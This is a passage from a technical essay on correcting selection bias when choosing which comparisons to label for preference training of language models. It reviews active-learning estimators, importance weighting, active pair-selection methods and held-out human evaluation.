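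A loss like DeDPO's, which subtracts judge error using a constant labeling probability, does not have this tolerance. Selection distorts its training labels, and a more flexible model would only fit the distorted labels more closely.

### Farquhar and colleagues' experiment

Researchers met this problem in active learning, which chooses the most informative examples to label, before they met it in preference training. In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) pointed out that the average loss on chosen examples is a biased estimate of the average over the pool, usually too high because the chosen examples are the hard ones. None of the 15 highly cited papers they looked at on active learning with images corrected for this bias.

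They proposed two corrected estimators. Take a pool of N examples, from which a team draws M one at a time without replacement. Let ℓₘ be the loss on the example drawn at step m, and qₘ the probability of drawing that example at that step. The plain unbiased risk estimator (PURE) is

(1/M) × sum over m of [1/(Nqₘ) + (M − m)/N] × ℓₘ.

The term 1/(Nqₘ) is the usual inverse probability weight. Alone, it would cover only the examples still in the pool at step m, since earlier ones can't be drawn again. The estimator therefore adds the known losses from earlier draws at every step, so the loss from step m appears M − m more times, each divided by N.

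PURE gives early draws more weight than later ones even when every draw is uniform. The levelled version (LURE) fixes that. It is the average of vₘ × ℓₘ over the M draws, with

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

Every weight is 1 under uniform drawing. In the running example's design, which has 1,000 labels, 80% of them for hard comparisons, the weight on the first draw is about 0.26 for a hard comparison and 3.97 for an easy one. For a fixed model, both estimators are unbiased if every remaining example has a positive chance of selection at each step.

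In linear regression, training with these weights lowered the loss on new data, and a few labels gave a nearly optimal fit. But a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on images of handwritten digits, had slightly worse test loss and accuracy with the weights than without them, even though they removed the bias in the estimated loss without raising its variance. In variations with clothing images, balanced classes and another kind of network, results with the weights were similar to those without them or slightly worse.

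Farquhar and colleagues' explanation is that two errors offset each other when a flexible network is trained on actively selected examples. The network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low, while active selection makes the loss too high. Correcting for selection removes only the second error, so the loss is still too low. In linear regression there was little overfitting to offset the selection bias, so the correction helped. They recommended the correction more strongly for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting to the labeled examples is no longer an issue.

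### What later work says about that result

*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) supports the finding but casts doubt on the explanation that selection bias and overfitting cancel out. It tested networks that adjust their own depth and so overfit less on small datasets. If the explanation were right, these networks should have gained from LURE, at least on the datasets where selection bias was larger than overfitting. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, apparently by mistake.) Across 40 repetitions on each regression dataset, LURE made almost no difference to test performance.

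Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights reduce bias but increase the variance of the trained model, and that the two effects roughly offset each other. They also object that overfitting appears in test error as variance, which adds to squared bias rather than cancelling it. I find their explanation more convincing, though it is a hypothesis and they did not measure bias and variance separately. Farquhar and colleagues reported low variance, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because they measured the variance of the estimated loss for a fixed network, not the variance of the trained network.

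*Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) repeated the comparison on handwritten digits and again found that the correction lowered a neural network's accuracy. Its own method, which changes the likelihood to account for the dependence between successive choices, raised accuracy.

These experiments weighted examples that already had correct or nearly correct labels, so they provide little evidence about the effect of subtracting an AI judge's error, which changes what the model learns to prefer. The gains from DeDPO and DB-DPO came mostly from that subtraction.

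### Do weights still matter after long training?

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, raised a more basic objection: weighting examples may have little lasting effect on a deep network. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but the effect faded over 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random seed.

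The likely reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly. Once it does, it can keep lowering the loss by making its scores more extreme, and the examples closest to the boundary come to account for most of the remaining loss. For linear networks, earlier theory shows that the boundary then settles as far as possible from those examples, so its position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

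By contrast, when Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the trained network favored the other class, and reweighting the loss did not undo this. Unlabeled comparisons are also missing from training on human labels, so selection could affect a fully fitted network in a way that weights can't correct.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) replied in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* with a formal account of how importance weights affect both the path of training and performance on new data. Byrd and Lipton had found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large network weights, preserves some of the effect of importance weighting, as does batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network. The size of the effect therefore depends on settings unrelated to the labeling probabilities. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also lists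 importance tempering, an alternative to weighting designed for overparameterized networks.

The objection could apply to DPO, because most comparisons have a single yes-or-no label, which a large language model can memorize. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit rewards often overfit and drift toward infinite magnitude, much like the extreme scores in Byrd and Lipton's account.

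But preference fine-tuning is usually short. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, and the predictions of the most unevenly weighted models took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four. A few epochs of DPO probably end while the weights still affect the model.

Two studies provide direct evidence that correcting for selection improves the trained model. In *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025) found weighted DPO useful when the training comparisons differ from those the model will face. Their poster of the same title describes three cases: training data that mix harmless and harmful responses, cultural labels from America and India for a model meant for India, and science fiction prompts mixed with science prompts.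 Win rates improved more in the harmlessness and science cases than in the cultural one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a better policy after weighting a reward model's training data toward the responses the current policy produces.

A team can avoid using weights by randomly discarding some of the overrepresented labels, but this can waste most of the data. If 800 labels are on hard examples and 200 are on easy ones, matching a pool that is 20% hard means keeping only 50 of the labels on hard examples and discarding the other 750. A less wasteful check is to train one model with weights and one without, then compare them on a random human-labeled sample.

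### Does choosing comparisons produce better policies?

Selection can also improve a policy directly, by focusing human labeling on the examples the model learns most from. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how often this happens, partly because they test different selection rules.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model itself to select which response pairs to label. Each round generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. The method picks 50 pairs whose effect on the model's parameters differs most from that of pairs already chosen, obtains labels, and runs DPO for four epochs. The chosen pairs generally led to higher average rewards than random ones across Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, on summarization and question answering. The advantage can shrink for larger models and noisy datasets, and the methods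 differed little in Llama-2's last round on one task.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in online DPO, where the current policy generates the candidate pairs throughout training. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and about 10,000 examples per dataset. The active rule first picks prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then pairs with the largest gap in DPO score. It did not significantly improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20.2 times as long.

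With DeBERTa, a weak judge, policies could also win over 90% of comparisons against the starting model while losing more than 10 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. Active selection did prevent some collapses in Gemma-2B. On the harmlessness task with one judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average (standard deviation 15.9 across runs), while active selection left it almost unchanged (+0.1, standard deviation 0.4).

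The two results are compatible. Oh and colleagues tested a rule from earlier work. Lin and colleagues used the same rule as a baseline, and it did worse than random on Llama-2. A large score gap can mean that the model already gets the answer right, so the label adds little.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a selection rule from its effect on the final policy. They draw n pairs at random from a chosen distribution D and prove upper and lower bounds on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. Up to constants, both bounds are proportional to

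trace(I × Σ⁻¹) / n.

The matrix I describes how strongly each direction of change in the parameters affects the policy's responses, and Σ describes how much pairs drawn from D reveal about that direction. Suppose there are two directions, each pair informs only one of them, and the policy is nine times as sensitive to the first. The trace is then lowest when the first direction gets three times as many labels as the second, which makes it 20% lower than with an equal split.

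In simulations with 12 features, this design cut the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with one earlier method and by 58% to 61% compared with a single-batch version of ActiveDPO. With 175 labeled comparisons of movie reviews, it gave GPT-2-large a better balance between reward and staying close to the starting model. On Anthropic's HH dataset, Pythia-2.8B had higher win rates when the design selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs for training than when the same number were chosen arbitrarily. However, active selection is mainly meant for cases where far fewer labels are available.

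Their theory assumes that the model can represent people's preferences exactly, the same condition under which selection can be ignored. The design records its sampling probabilities, but the best distribution may give many pairs zero probability, so a team that wanted to reuse the labels to correct a judge would have to mix in some uniform sampling.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), Zhao and Jun look for comparisons whose winner is still in doubt. Their simpler rule picks the pair with the largest value of

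(half-width of the confidence interval for the score difference) − |estimated score difference|.

Even a wide interval identifies the winner if it lies entirely above zero, so the rule assigns no labels to that comparison while others remain uncertain. The HH experiment used a linear reward model on top of a frozen Gemma 2 network and added labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the model trained with this rule predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than models trained with five other selection methods, including random sampling. It also chose better responses from sets of eight, although some intervals for the improvement included zero.

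Always choosing near-ties for labeling can give poor results. In a simulation with 60 easy and 40 hard comparisons, the hard ones all varied along the same additional direction. A rule that picked the comparisons with the smallest estimated score differences left most other directions unexplored and did much worse than every alternative.

Zhao and Jun also assume a correct model, but their formal guarantee still requires a final round of fresh labels on the chosen comparisons. Their confidence bound doesn't allow earlier answers to influence which labels enter the final fit. They don't establish how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it.

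### How these papers measured success

| Paper | Source of training labels | Evaluation of responses | Random human-labeled test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A reward model | The same reward model, on 100 prompts | No |
| Oh and colleagues | AI judges | AI judges and capability benchmarks | No |
| Han and colleagues, HH experiment | Human labels in HH | GPT-4.1 | No |
| Zhao and Jun | Human labels in HH | Two reward models, with no policy training | Yes, for reward-model accuracy |

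Only Zhao and Jun report an evaluation on randomly held-out human labels, and it tests only the reward model. None of the four papers reports an unbiased estimate of how often people prefer the final policy. ActiveDPO's results show that it learns one reward model's preferences, including any mistakes, from fewer labels.

None of these studies weights the training loss to correct for selection either. They test whether choosing comparisons improves the trained model, not whether correcting for that choice does.

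### Why evaluation needs its own random sample

A team can choose its training comparisons freely if it keeps a separate random gold subset for evaluation. The chosen comparisons are a poor test even when weighted correctly, because the model was trained on them. The random subset also lets the team compare selection rules, or weighted and unweighted training, without assuming that any of the models is correctly specified.

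Reserving labels for evaluation leaves fewer for training. If a team with 1,000 labels reserves 300, the standard error of a corrected win rate in the running example is about 2.1 points, compared with 1.2 if it used all 1,000 for evaluation. The team can use the other 700 labels on the examples that would improve the model most.

The random subset becomes outdated when training changes the responses. Suppose a judge overstates the old policy's win rate against a fixed baseline by 6 points, mainly because it overrates long answers. Training against this judge makes the answers longer, and the overstatement grows to 15 points. If the new policy's win rate is 70% under the judge, the old correction lowers it to 64%, but the true win rate is 55%. The overlap assumption fails because responses that only the new policy produces had no chance of being in the old sample.

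Reward models go out of date in the same way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that they are typically inaccurate outside the distribution they were trained on, and training moves the policy's responses outside that distribution. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on the starting model's responses.

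That paper's remedy is to reweight the old comparisons and retrain the reward model periodically, since doing so after every update would take too much compute. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses during training, and reports faster learning and better results on a separate test set. Both methods can improve training, but neither measures how often the judge is wrong about the new responses.

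For each policy it reports on, a team therefore needs to draw prompts at random, generate new responses, and have people label a random sample of the comparisons. If it uses these estimates to pick the best of many checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), it should not report the winner's estimate as its result. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and each estimate had an independent standard error of 2.1 points, the best-looking one would appear about 4 points better than it was. Labeling a second random sample after the choice removes this bias.
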